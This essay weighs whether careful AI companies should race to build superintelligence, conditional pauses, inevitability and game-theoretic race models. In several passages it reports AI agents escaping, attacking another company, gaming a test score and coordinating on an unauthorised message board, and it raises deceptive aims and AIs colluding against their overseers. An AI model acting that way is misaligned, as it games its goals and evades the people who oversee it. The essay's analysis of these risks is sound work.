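The build-first reply assumes that a careful developer would have a much better chance of making superintelligence safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, deny this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers grow an AI rather than design it. Training rewards a model for behaving well, but many different aims could produce the same good behaviour during training and different behaviour later. They compare this with evolution, which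 gave our ancestors a taste for sugar because sugar contained energy, yet people invented sweeteners with no energy once they could make whatever they liked.

A superintelligence with similarly odd aims would have uses for the land, energy and materials that people need, and would be able to take them. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they could not learn from this one because everyone would be dead. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it hardly matters who builds the system. They want a treaty that would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

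Some invented numbers show how much depends on whether they are right. Suppose a worldwide halt would make everyone safe. A company can build superintelligence carefully, in which case humanity survives with probability c. Or it can stop, which brings about a worldwide halt with probability h and otherwise leaves a careless rival to build, in which case humanity survives with probability r. Stopping is the better choice if

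h + (1 − h)r > c

Someone who roughly agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares might put c at 5 percent and r at 1 percent. The company should then stop if that has more than about a 4 percent chance of causing a halt. Someone as hopeful as Alexander is about a well-run Plan C might put c at 90 percent and r at 60 percent, and would want the company to stop only if the chance of causing a halt were above 75 percent. The two could agree completely about China, OpenAI and the prospects for a treaty, and still disagree about whether to stop.

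The July 2026 escape fits part of the book's argument, since OpenAI's agents pursued a high test score in a way nobody intended. But OpenAI found out, and its engineers could study what went wrong, so the incident doesn't show that the first serious failure will be the last. Hubinger's admission also gives Yudkowsky and Soares limited support. It confirms that a leading developer has no plan today, which is less than they claim, since researchers might still find one in time.

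Alexander is more hopeful partly because he thinks models take on some human virtue as they learn to imitate human writing. Zvi calls this highly misleading because it implies that a model is virtuous after pretraining until its makers corrupt it with further training. He is still unsure how hard alignment will be. Even if it is manageable, he thinks companies might carry out a workable method badly, or succeed and have no acceptable plan for a world full of obedient superintelligences. In *Being Against Handoverism*, he writes that every plan he knows of ends with AIs in charge or with something at least as bad, except not building them.

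People who favour building first can accept that alignment is unsolved and still want careful developers to be the ones working on it. This is reasonable if alignment is difficult but possible. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a careful company would help most by convincing everyone else to stop, and it is much harder to believe a company that says this while it continues to build.

### Whether it is wrong no matter what others do

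Some opponents of building first think the decision depends on more than the odds. Zvi calls it "deontologically evil" to build something that might kill everyone. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong in themselves, even when they lead to better results. Zvi isn't a deontologist, and he allows that the benefits might sometimes justify such an act. He only insists that people who do it admit what they are doing.

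Alexander tried to show that this standard condemns too many people, because anyone who pays to use a frontier model helps fund the next one. Zvi finds the comparison appalling. One subscriber makes almost no difference to how fast AI advances, while a researcher who designs the next model works on it directly. The distinction is sound, but it is a matter of degree, since a large corporate customer falls somewhere in between.

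Coxon's moral objection was that a private company was taking the gamble for everyone else without their permission. An elected government could partly answer him by authorising the work after a public debate. But a vote doesn't make a superintelligence any safer, so it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks building one is wrong in itself. Alexander replies to both objections that refusing to take part can also harm people. He supports trying as hard as possible for a mutual pause, but in an answer that Pace quotes, he wrote that failing to get one doesn't oblige the better side to surrender.

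### Time, and who gets the lead

Every strong new competitor probably brings superintelligence closer, which leaves less time for alignment research and for negotiating a treaty. Zvi thinks this is obviously true to some extent, and that people should argue about how much. Bringing the date forward by two weeks does little harm, but a company that brings it forward by a year may use up time that no amount of good safety research can replace.

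Supporters of building first can answer that a month of alignment work with today's models might be worth much more than a month in 2023, and a month just before superintelligence might be worth more still. On this view, a country that pauses early uses up its lead. By the time a pause would do the most good, its rivals will have caught up, and it won't be able to pause again without falling behind.

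The strength of this reply depends on how fast the rivals move when the leader slows down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if its companies couldn't draw on American work. Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and sometimes benefit from theft. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would also get new models to learn from about six months later, so the gap might hardly change. Limits on American companies' computing power would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

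These estimates weaken the claim that any American slowdown would give China the lead in AI. They provide less support for a complete stop, because a rival that continues development, however slowly, will eventually overtake a country that has stopped. They also have little bearing on competition between companies within one country. If Anthropic stopped tomorrow, OpenAI could continue from very near the frontier.

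### Whether resignations change anything

Zvi describes what followed Coxon's posts as a preference cascade. In a preference cascade, many people keep an opinion to themselves because they think they are alone, then feel safer voicing it once a few others do. Safety researchers had resigned with similar warnings before. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had 6 million views, a small fraction of Coxon's.

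Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* recounts that Amodei published his call to pace the frontier four days after Coxon resigned, and that two rival chief executives backed it the same day. Senator Ted Cruz called the posts "scary as hell". A month later, Zvi's *AI #189* reported another resignation and a day of testimony in New York City.

But Coxon's timing was good. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun says public anger about data centres was already growing when news broke that AI agents had escaped and attacked another company. Senator Bernie Sanders was already drafting a bill for a pause. Coxon's resignation probably sped up a change that had begun without him. It also affected the public more than the government, since the accord that Donald Trump had AI companies sign that month put no limit on speed.

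Resignations also have drawbacks. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, so his departure didn't weaken Anthropic's safety work. An alignment researcher's departure does, and the successor may be less worried. The reaction to Coxon also depended on people who had stayed. Hubinger's reply mattered because he was still in charge of alignment science at Anthropic, and if everyone like him had quit years earlier, nobody inside could have confirmed what Coxon wrote. The evidence from September therefore favours some people resigning publicly while others stay and speak honestly, and doesn't support the plank that they should all leave.

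A backlash is also possible. Zvi reports that opponents are trying to stop the cascade by attacking anyone connected with AI safety, especially effective altruists, in the hope of making the issue partisan. Grace thinks people in the field are too afraid of involving the public, which some of them picture as a wild god that no one should wake.

### Irving's conditional pause

Geoffrey Irving accepts the objection that a company shouldn't surrender its lead for nothing. His pause is an offer to rivals that the company can take back, and it would work like this:

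1. A frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs. It may also stop smaller experiments meant to make models more capable.
2. It defines the pause in terms of its own projects and teams. It doesn't have to negotiate a definition with anyone, and it disrupts the rest of its work as little as possible.
3. It moves the people affected to alignment and to products instead of dismissing them.
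4. It offers to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition, so that their pauses gradually become compatible.
5. If the pause doesn't lead others to pause, it starts training again.

A company gives up much less by pausing temporarily than by stopping for good. Suppose it is six months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for three months. If nobody else pauses, it resumes with a lead of about three months, some extra alignment research and better products. But Rodriguez points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and researchers with a better model. OpenAI nevertheless paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, and later released Astra. That pause wasn't a test of Irving's idea, since OpenAI did not ask anyone to join it.

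Irving thinks it can be at least as easy to get a company to pause unilaterally as to get it to promise to pause if others do, even though the promise would require it to give up nothing until its rivals acted. A company that pauses unilaterally only has to decide about its own work. To keep a conditional promise, executives would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether their rivals had really paused and what those rivals were likely to do next, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence. If a competitor announces a pause but keeps buying chips, it may be cheating or it may be serving more customers, and a company that doesn't want to pause can always choose the suspicious reading.

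Irving's plan ends with the same difficulty, because the company must then decide whether enough others have followed. A rival might halt its largest training run but continue with smaller ones. By then, though, rivals have seen the company pause, which is better evidence of good faith than a promise.

Acting alone also has a legal advantage. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, warns that courts could treat an agreement among AI companies to slow down as an illegal agreement to restrict output, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A company that decides on its own to pause makes no such agreement. It would need more care, and perhaps the government's help, once it began working out a common definition with its competitors.

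Supporters of Plan C can still object that a company that uses up three months of its lead now won't have them later, when safety work could matter more. That is a real drawback, but everyone would learn whether rivals respond to a pause. The build-first argument depends on rivals not responding, and no leading company has yet tested that by making the offer and waiting for a response.

### Vitalik's objection and his alternative

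Vitalik Buterin would object to Plan C even if it had good odds. He starts from a rule he learned partly from Alexander's older essays, that people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Plan C fails this test because every side can adopt it. An American company that distrusts China and a Chinese company that distrusts America can both follow it, each sincerely believing it is the careful one. The founding of OpenAI and then of Anthropic fits this pattern.

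Vitalik also questions how often a conflict has one right side. He quotes a Chinese podcast about a bitter dispute among Bitcoin users over how the network should grow. Both camps had worthy ideals and risked a great deal for them. If most conflicts are like that, people who show their opponents no mercy because they are sure they are right will often destroy something just as good as what they are defending. He thinks AI circles around San Francisco have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking, and that this is why even gentle people there now favour a race.

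Alexander can answer that he puts bargaining first and would race only if it fails. But a Chinese strategist could say the same, and each might give up on bargaining early because the other seemed ready to do so. Vitalik's objection is strongest against companies that haven't seriously tried to bargain, and weaker against one that has made a real offer, such as Irving's pause, and had it refused.

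Vitalik proposed his alternative, "d/acc", in a 2023 essay, "My techno-optimism". The "d" stands mainly for defensive, and also for decentralised and democratic. He wants people to speed up technologies that protect everyone without giving anybody power over others. Better ventilation and faster vaccines would make pandemics less dangerous, whoever started them. Software mathematically proven free of certain flaws would be harder to hack. These technologies pass his moral test because every country would be safer if they all adopted them.

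In January 2025 he added an emergency brake for use if defence wasn't enough. Large AI chips would need fresh approval every week from three international bodies, with each approval covering either all such chips or none. Governments could then cut the world's AI computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Nobody could use the brake to stop a rival while continuing alone, so it doesn't depend on the good side controlling it. But it would need the cooperation of the few countries that design and make the chips, which is nearly as hard to get as a treaty.

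Defenders of building first can fairly reply that the best example of defensive technology so far, Anthropic's use of Claude Mythos to find and repair security flaws, was possible only because Anthropic had a frontier model before attackers did. Defence is also easier in some fields than in others, and ventilation would help little against a hostile superintelligence. Vitalik's approach works best if AI advances slowly enough for people to install the defences, so it is a stronger argument for pacing AI development than for any particular company to stop.

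### Naam's case for many AIs

Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, shares Vitalik's distrust of a careful few but doesn't want anyone to stop. In an interview he republished as Naam (2026), *Plural AI*, he argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that AI should be in as many hands as possible. He was born in Egypt under a dictatorship and left at three. His father learned how much the government had lied only after reaching America, where he could read uncensored books.

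Naam compares AI to the printing press and the internet, and rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. He cites a 1501 decree in which Pope Alexander VI acknowledged that printing could spread useful books but insisted on full control of the presses because printing could also spread evil ones. Within a generation Martin Luther was using the press to break the Church's monopoly. Naam argues that powerful people have often called a technology too dangerous for the public when it mainly threatened them.

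He thinks broad access especially helps defenders, because thousands of organisations could use AI to secure their own systems without waiting for one company's help. He expects more break-ins in the near term, since attackers adapt faster, but believes defence will win in the long run. He says many attackers already use closed commercial models by tricking their safeguards, so keeping models closed doesn't keep them out of criminal hands. He also doubts that any one company will dominate, because customers can switch models at almost no cost. He would like people to use each developer's AIs to check those of other developers.

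The history of the printing press is a good reason not to trust whoever asks for control, whether a pope or a careful AI company. But unlike AI agents, a printing press can't act by itself. According to Holland & Knight, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, running two different models, took part in the July 2026 escape and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board that nobody had authorised. AIs that people use to check one another might also learn to cooperate against those people, though models from rival companies may be less likely to do so than models from the same company.

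Naam says he would stop preferring many AIs if he really believed that a model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction. Hubinger and Coxon already believe something close to that. If they are right, every additional developer of the strongest models increases the risk of extinction.

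## Whether advanced AI will be built regardless

People who think advanced AI is coming anyway may believe any of three things:

- Somebody will build superintelligence eventually.
- If one company stayed out, others would build it about as soon.
- No agreement among companies or governments could delay it for long.

The claim that superintelligence will eventually be built is the easiest of these to believe, but it can't support the build-first argument alone. Suppose superintelligence is certain to arrive by 2100. A company whose work moved the date from 2045 to 2030 would take away 15 years in which people could have learned to control it. The company could respond that it is replaceable, meaning that someone else would do the same work if it didn't. If rivals would build superintelligence by 2030 anyway, the company would gain no time by staying out. Alternatively, it could admit that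 it speeds up AI but argue that no agreement could delay AI. The lost years would then matter less, because nobody could have used them to negotiate a treaty.

Dario Amodei has made both of the stronger claims. Many people move from the claim that advanced AI will eventually arrive to these stronger claims without noticing. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) describes a habit of treating a temporary delay as no delay.

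### The case for inevitability

The boldest recent defence of the view that advanced AI is inevitable is *The future of AI is already written* (2025), by Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, the founders of the automation start-up Mechanize. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put barriers in its way, but the water still reaches the valley floor. Each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depended on ground lenses, and they argue that once those earlier technologies exist, someone usually discovers the new one soon afterwards.

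Their best evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in the spring of 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The psychologist Dean Simonton gathered 1,546 cases of parallel discovery, which the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) takes to show that inventors are largely interchangeable. Civilisations with no contact with each other also developed many of the same technologies, including writing, irrigation and metalworking. AI seems to fit the pattern. Matthew Barnett and colleagues estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first existed around 2020, and OpenAI trained it two years later.

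Hall and Héroult's independent invention of the same aluminium process is good evidence for replaceability. If Hall had never lived, the world would have had cheap aluminium at about the same time. But nobody had asked Hall and Héroult to stop, so their case is weak evidence about whether an agreement could have stopped them.

Simultaneous invention is also compatible with long delays. Suppose many inventors work independently, and on average one of them will find a given invention within ten years. The standard formula for rare, independent events gives a 26 percent chance that two or more find it, a 37 percent chance that exactly one does, and a 37 percent chance that nobody does. About two in five of the inventions made in that decade would have more than one inventor, yet more than a third of the possible inventions would not have been made.

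Inventions have sometimes taken much longer than they needed to. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but Grace points out that nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Large companies are less likely to overlook AI now that they make so much money from it.

Matthew Barnett and his co-founders also explain why some attempts to restrain technology succeed. Countries can give up nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job, but nuclear weapons have no substitute, so many countries built them. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. American controls on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. The three founders conclude that people can't forgo a technology that gives quick and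 overwhelming advantages.

Even so, Mechanize's founders accept that people may be able to delay such a technology. Their essay therefore argues mainly that it will arrive eventually, and their reason to hurry is a separate claim that automating all work would be very good. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a writer who accepts much of their determinism, criticizes them for giving this claim a paragraph and a half and no evidence. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded another AI start-up, argues that people can at least choose which technologies to develop faster. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that humanity may become better at acting together, so its past failures don't show what it can do in the future. Mechanize's founders end by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable", which would be pointless if people couldn't affect when the technology arrives.

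Their point about substitutes also supports their opponents' case. A country that gave up superintelligence could keep using the AI it already has, and Rodriguez argues that today's models could still transform science and medicine. These models are an imperfect substitute for superintelligence, especially for military use, but a country would lose much less by halting development than by giving up AI altogether.

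### Technologies that people held back

Grace lists valuable technologies that people have slowed or avoided because of worries about safety or ethics. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, collected further cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay for Verfassungsblog. He has since put the number of candidates at about 160, many of which need more study. Some are doubtful. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries were probably a bigger reason.

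Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, is the case that began most like AI. In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg feared that certain experiments could create a dangerous microbe, and asked their colleagues to stop them. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California and replaced the halt with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. As with AI, the people developing the technology warned about it, and nobody knew how great the danger was. But the halt lasted only months and affected few laboratories, which had little money at stake. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for a short pause that ends when researchers have better safeguards, but a weak one for giving up a technology.

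Human cloning is a better example of lasting restraint. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and no one is known to have cloned a person since. Grace notes that countries have also avoided genetically modifying people, without an explicit agreement, even though doing so might make them more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist there who edited the genes of babies. Mechanize's founders reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They are right that this makes cloning a poor guide to AI. A clone of a great physicist would need about 25 years to become a physicist, while a company can earn money from a new AI model within a week of releasing it.

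Other cases involve much larger sums. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger:

- Spraying particles into the upper atmosphere might prevent $1–10 trillion of climate damage a year and cost only $1–10 billion, but scientists and activists have blocked most research on it.
- Safety rules have made nuclear power stations about ten times as expensive to build in the United States, and Italy banned them.
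- Deliberately infecting volunteers to test covid vaccines might have saved more than a month and many thousands of lives, but nobody ran such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines.

These cases show that social norms and regulators can prevent something worth billions. But AI Impacts notes an important weakness in the comparison with AI, which is that no single company or country could have collected most of the benefits. A company that builds a better AI can collect a lot of them. Inspectors can also easily recognise a nuclear power station, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look like one updating a search engine. Finally, stopping nine reactors out of ten prevents most of the danger, but a single superintelligence might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

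Governments have given up military power too. According to Maas, they started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States never built Edward Teller's proposed bomb, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. However, some of the governments that abandoned programmes were relying on an ally's weapons, and a bomb the size of Teller's had little military use. The Soviet Union secretly kept developing biological weapons even after signing a treaty against them. These cases suggest that governments can limit how many countries have a weapon, but they don't show that governments can prevent the first country from building it.

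Maas himself warns that AI lacks several features that helped restraint in the past. Some abandoned projects needed many years of work before they would pay off, and a single institution controlled them, whereas AI earns money at every stage and several companies build it. He also thought in 2022 that public opposition was weak, but Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans now think AI is moving too fast.

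History therefore shows that people don't always build whatever is profitable or powerful. But there is no recorded case of people giving up, for long, something that offered both profit and power as quickly as AI does. A delay of several months or years looks much more achievable than a permanent ban, and the build-first argument holds only if such a delay is also infeasible.

### Whether an agreement could still delay AI

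An agreement to delay AI needs something that governments can count and inspect, and chips are the best candidate. *The Closing Window* (2026), by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not Mechanize's Matthew Barnett), examines how governments could lose this option. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 advanced chips, and a handful of factories make nearly all of them. Governments could require owners to move large groups of chips into monitored data centres, ban training runs above a certain size, and restrict research that would make the limit useless. People could keep using existing models.

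Limits on chips would work less well each year, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. Estimates of the reduction run from threefold to sixtyfold a year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, at the slow rate it would take about 400 similar chips five years from now and two chips ten years from now. At the fast rate, a single chip would be enough within three years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes limits on research as well as on chips, since progress in either one can make up for restrictions on the other.

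A dangerous model would also be much harder to control once it existed. It could run on a few chips, and the files of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A government that deleted its copy could not prove to a rival that it had kept no others.

The political obstacles are at least as serious. Inspectors would need access to military data centres, and Donald Trump rejected cooperation with China on AI safety in October 2026. But Peter Barnett notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Leaders may also come to see a halt as good for their own countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to challenge the assumption that pausing goes against a state's interest. If leaders believed that even the winner would probably lose control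 of a superintelligence, they would see nothing to gain by winning. Grace compares such an AI to a useless machine that nobody bothers to build. But leaders disagree about the danger, and one optimistic leader with enough chips could restart the race.

It is too early to say that no agreement could delay AI. An agreement is technically possible today, and whether it is politically possible depends partly on people who have barely tried to reach one. If they wait, an agreement may become impossible.

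### What one company adds

A company can assess its effect on the race by asking how many months sooner superintelligence will arrive because the company joined, and how much more likely the winner is to be careful as a result.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful developer wins and 30 percent if a careless one does. Each percentage point added to the chance of a careful winner then lowers the overall risk by 0.2 points. Suppose also that each month of lost preparation raises the risk by 0.5 points. If the company brings superintelligence forward by m months and makes a careful winner d points likelier, joining lowers the risk when

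0.2d > 0.5m

So d has to be more than 2.5 times m. The table shows how the overall risk changes.

| Superintelligence arrives earlier by | Careful winner 5 points likelier | Careful winner 20 points likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Risk falls by 0.5 points | Risk falls by 3.5 points |
| 6 months | Risk rises by 2 points | Risk falls by 1 point |
| 12 months | Risk rises by 5 points | Risk rises by 2 points |

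If a company is replaceable, m is close to zero, and even a small increase in the chance of a careful winner justifies joining. Someone who thinks no agreement could delay AI would also put a lower value on each month of delay. If a month were worth only 0.1 points, a company that brought superintelligence forward by a year would need to make a careful winner 6 points more likely, instead of 30. The fact that AI will eventually be built doesn't change m or the value of a month.

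The two numbers also tend to rise together. A company with a 5 percent chance of winning can raise the chance of a careful winner by at most 5 points, unless it also makes its rivals more careful. To raise it by 20 points, the company has to be one of the strongest developers in the world, and a company that strong is likely to frighten its rivals into spending more. Amodei's hope that rivals will copy good practices is therefore very important to his case, because such copying would let Anthropic reduce the risk without winning.

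A researcher deciding whether to take a job can make the same calculation on a smaller scale. If they turn it down and the company hires someone nearly as good, progress slows only by the difference between what the two would have contributed. That difference may be large for a brilliant researcher and close to zero for an average one.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Suppose a company calculates that its decision whether to build superintelligence will change neither when it arrives nor who builds it first. Some people would say that the company may build it with a clear conscience. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). One of his examples was a scientist who admits that developing chemical weapons is wrong but takes the job because somebody else would otherwise take it.

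Glover also imagined a hundred hungry bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit steals one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that if it takes a hundred such acts to cause a noticeable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. On this view, if 5,000 researchers together brought superintelligence forward by five years, each would be responsible for about nine hours of that time.

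A replaceable company can argue that the harm would have happened without it, whereas the bandits argued that each act did too little harm to matter. Glover thought the company's kind of argument was sometimes a fair defence, but that people who use it often overlook side effects, such as the example they set for others.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines two men who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference, because the victim would have died anyway. If we looked only at the effects of each act by itself, we would have to say that neither gunman harmed him, which is absurd. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. By this reasoning, if two companies were each about to build a disastrous AI, neither could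 excuse itself by saying the other would have built one anyway.

Parfit's account also offers careful companies a possible defence. He holds that the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. In another of his cases, a poisoner gives a man a drink that will soon kill him painfully. A bystander can save someone else's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once and painlessly, and he does it because the man is already dying. The poisoner alone is to blame, because if the poisoner had acted differently, the bystander would have too, and the man would have lived.

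A careful AI company would like to say that it is building advanced AI only because others have already created the danger. To use this defence honestly, it has to be willing to stop if its rivals do. Demis Hassabis has said he thinks he would support a pause on those terms. The defence is harder for Dario Amodei to use, because he has called stopping undesirable as well as infeasible. It also fails if every company is building only because the others are. In that case no one company is to blame for the danger, and any of them might have ended the race by stopping first.

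Governments make the same excuse for selling arms. In 2016 Boris Johnson, then Britain's foreign secretary, told Parliament that if Britain stopped supplying Saudi Arabia during its war in Yemen, other countries with fewer scruples would take its place. The build-first argument likewise claims that others would step in and be less careful. Johnson's argument is weaker than it sounds, because an air force that flies British jets needs British parts and engineers, and would take years to switch to another supplier.

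The best reply is that refusing to sell can change what other sellers do. In 1992 the United States stopped exporting anti-personnel landmines, although other countries could have supplied its customers. Dozens of governments adopted similar bans over the next few years. In 1997 most of the world's countries agreed to a treaty outlawing the mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and landmines were worth far less than AI. But it would have been wrong to assume in 1992 that every other seller would carry on, because many of them stopped.

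### How the belief could make itself true

The belief that advanced AI is inevitable can be a hyperstition, the term Nick Land's circle used for ideas that come true because people act on them. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces one version of this belief to the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that the rewards were so great that people would do anything to be first. The paper concludes that if human-level AI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Fisher and Severini also doubted that anyone could confidently predict AI would transform society. The advances of 2026 have weakened that doubt, but the argument about competition doesn't depend on it.

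Company leaders have encouraged the belief that advanced AI will be built regardless. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses a 2024 essay in which Sam Altman describes AI as the result of thousands of years of discovery, after which people worked out how to melt sand and turn it into computer chips. This account makes AI seem to follow naturally from history and leaves out the investors and executives who chose to build it. The writer Ruxandra Teslo says, in a remark that Zvi reprints in *Being Against Handoverism*, that some of the people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they can't stop on their own.

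The belief that advanced AI will be built regardless can prevent an agreement to limit it. A government that considers a treaty hopeless has little reason to track chips or develop ways to inspect data centres. If chips then spread to thousands of unknown places, a treaty may really become hopeless.

It is hard to tell whether a belief caused a race or merely predicted one, because companies would spend heavily on AI for profit anyway. Internal records would help if they showed that a company sped up in response to a rival's project that didn't exist or was much further behind than the company thought. The best-known example of such a response is the atomic bomb, which scientists built because they feared a German one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) denied that a race was under way in mid-2025, even though company leaders and American officials were already talking about one. If that was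 right, the talk came before the race, which is some evidence that it helped start it.

Better evidence would come from a case where companies' beliefs about their rivals changed but their technology and customers did not. If one leading company verifiably paused, as Irving proposes, and the others then cut their training plans, fear of rivals must have been driving much of their speed. If the others carried on, profit or their own enthusiasm would be the likelier explanation, and the claim that losing any one company would barely delay AI would look much stronger.

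## What race models predict, and how long a lead lasts

Plan C depends on a careful company getting ahead and then giving up speed for safety. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, to study when a developer in a race could do so without losing. Their models leave out most of what goes on in a real company, so the percentages they produce aren't forecasts. But the models show what has to be true for a lead to make anyone safer.

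### How a lead can pay for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams racing to build the first powerful AI under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds its AI first.
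- The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the best team chooses safety level s, the second can win only by lowering its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also its chance of building a safe AI. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect s(1 − e). The two choices are equally good when

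s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e

The leader can raise its safety level to Δ/e, its lead divided by the level of enmity, or to 1 if that is lower, before the second team has a reason to cut corners and overtake it. A lead of 0.8 means that the leader could take 80 percent of all possible precautions and still tie with a rival that took none. With enmity at 1, a leader that far ahead chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. A leader that is only 0.1 ahead leaves a 90 percent chance.

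This supports part of Plan C, since a team with a large lead does take more care in this model. But it does so because it is ahead, not because it has better values than its rivals. The model therefore supports a large lead for any team, and a new competitor tends to shrink the lead. If µ is 1, the average gap between the best two teams is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with µ at 1, and shows the chance of disaster.

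| What each team knows | 2 teams, enmity 1 | 5 teams, enmity 1 | 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 5 teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility both raise the risk. The risk also depends on how much a team can gain by cutting corners. When the teams are almost equally skilled, the most reckless one wins, and nobody takes any precautions. The one exception is that extra teams can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner will probably be skilled enough to win without cutting corners.

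The more surprising result is that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know about their own or each other's capabilities. Teams that know nothing about anyone's capability all choose the same safety level. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risks, and so does a leader that learns a rival is close behind. Real companies have partial knowledge. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models companies that can observe a rival's capabilities only after a delay, because a company has its best AI models before outsiders see them.

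Inspectors could confirm that a company has stopped training without revealing how good its models are, so this result doesn't necessarily count against the inspections that a pause would need. *Racing to the Precipice* also models teams that have no agreement for inspectors to check.

In the model, a careful company can also lower the chance of disaster by losing the race. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead. It would normally choose a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70 percent chance of disaster. If it refuses to go below 0.8, its rival can overtake it with a safety level of just under 0.5. The leader then loses, but the chance of disaster falls to about 50 percent because the rival can win without lowering safety as much.

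The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a similar result from a 2026 model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn. If one company can convince its rivals that it will go slowly, they slow down too. This is encouraging for Irving's conditional pause, although a company that plans to resume if nobody follows is making a weaker commitment. The model also shows why a race can continue even after everyone expects it to do more harm than good. A company that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe that a rival caused, so it might as well compete for the prize.

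### When a leader's pause invites a sprint

Researchers at KU Leuven, the Future of Life Institute (a non-profit that wants a ban on superintelligence until it is safe) and elsewhere applied similar reasoning to two countries in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Each country either races or pauses. If a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance that people lose control of its superintelligence. A pausing country can still win, and its AI will be completely safe, but its chance of winning is lower. Four quantities determine what the countries do:

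- the capability gap between the leader and the follower
- the winner's advantage, W, which runs from 0 (the loser benefits as much as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing)
- the cost of losing control, C, as a multiple of the value of winning safely
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result depend less on who is ahead

The game has four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony" both countries pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each will pause if it expects the other to, and race if it doesn't. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the follower races. The table gives the outcomes for W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

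| Cost of losing control | Equal countries | Leader ahead by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the value of winning | Preemption | Subversion |
| 3 times | Trust | Subversion |
| 5 times | Trust | Safe Harmony |
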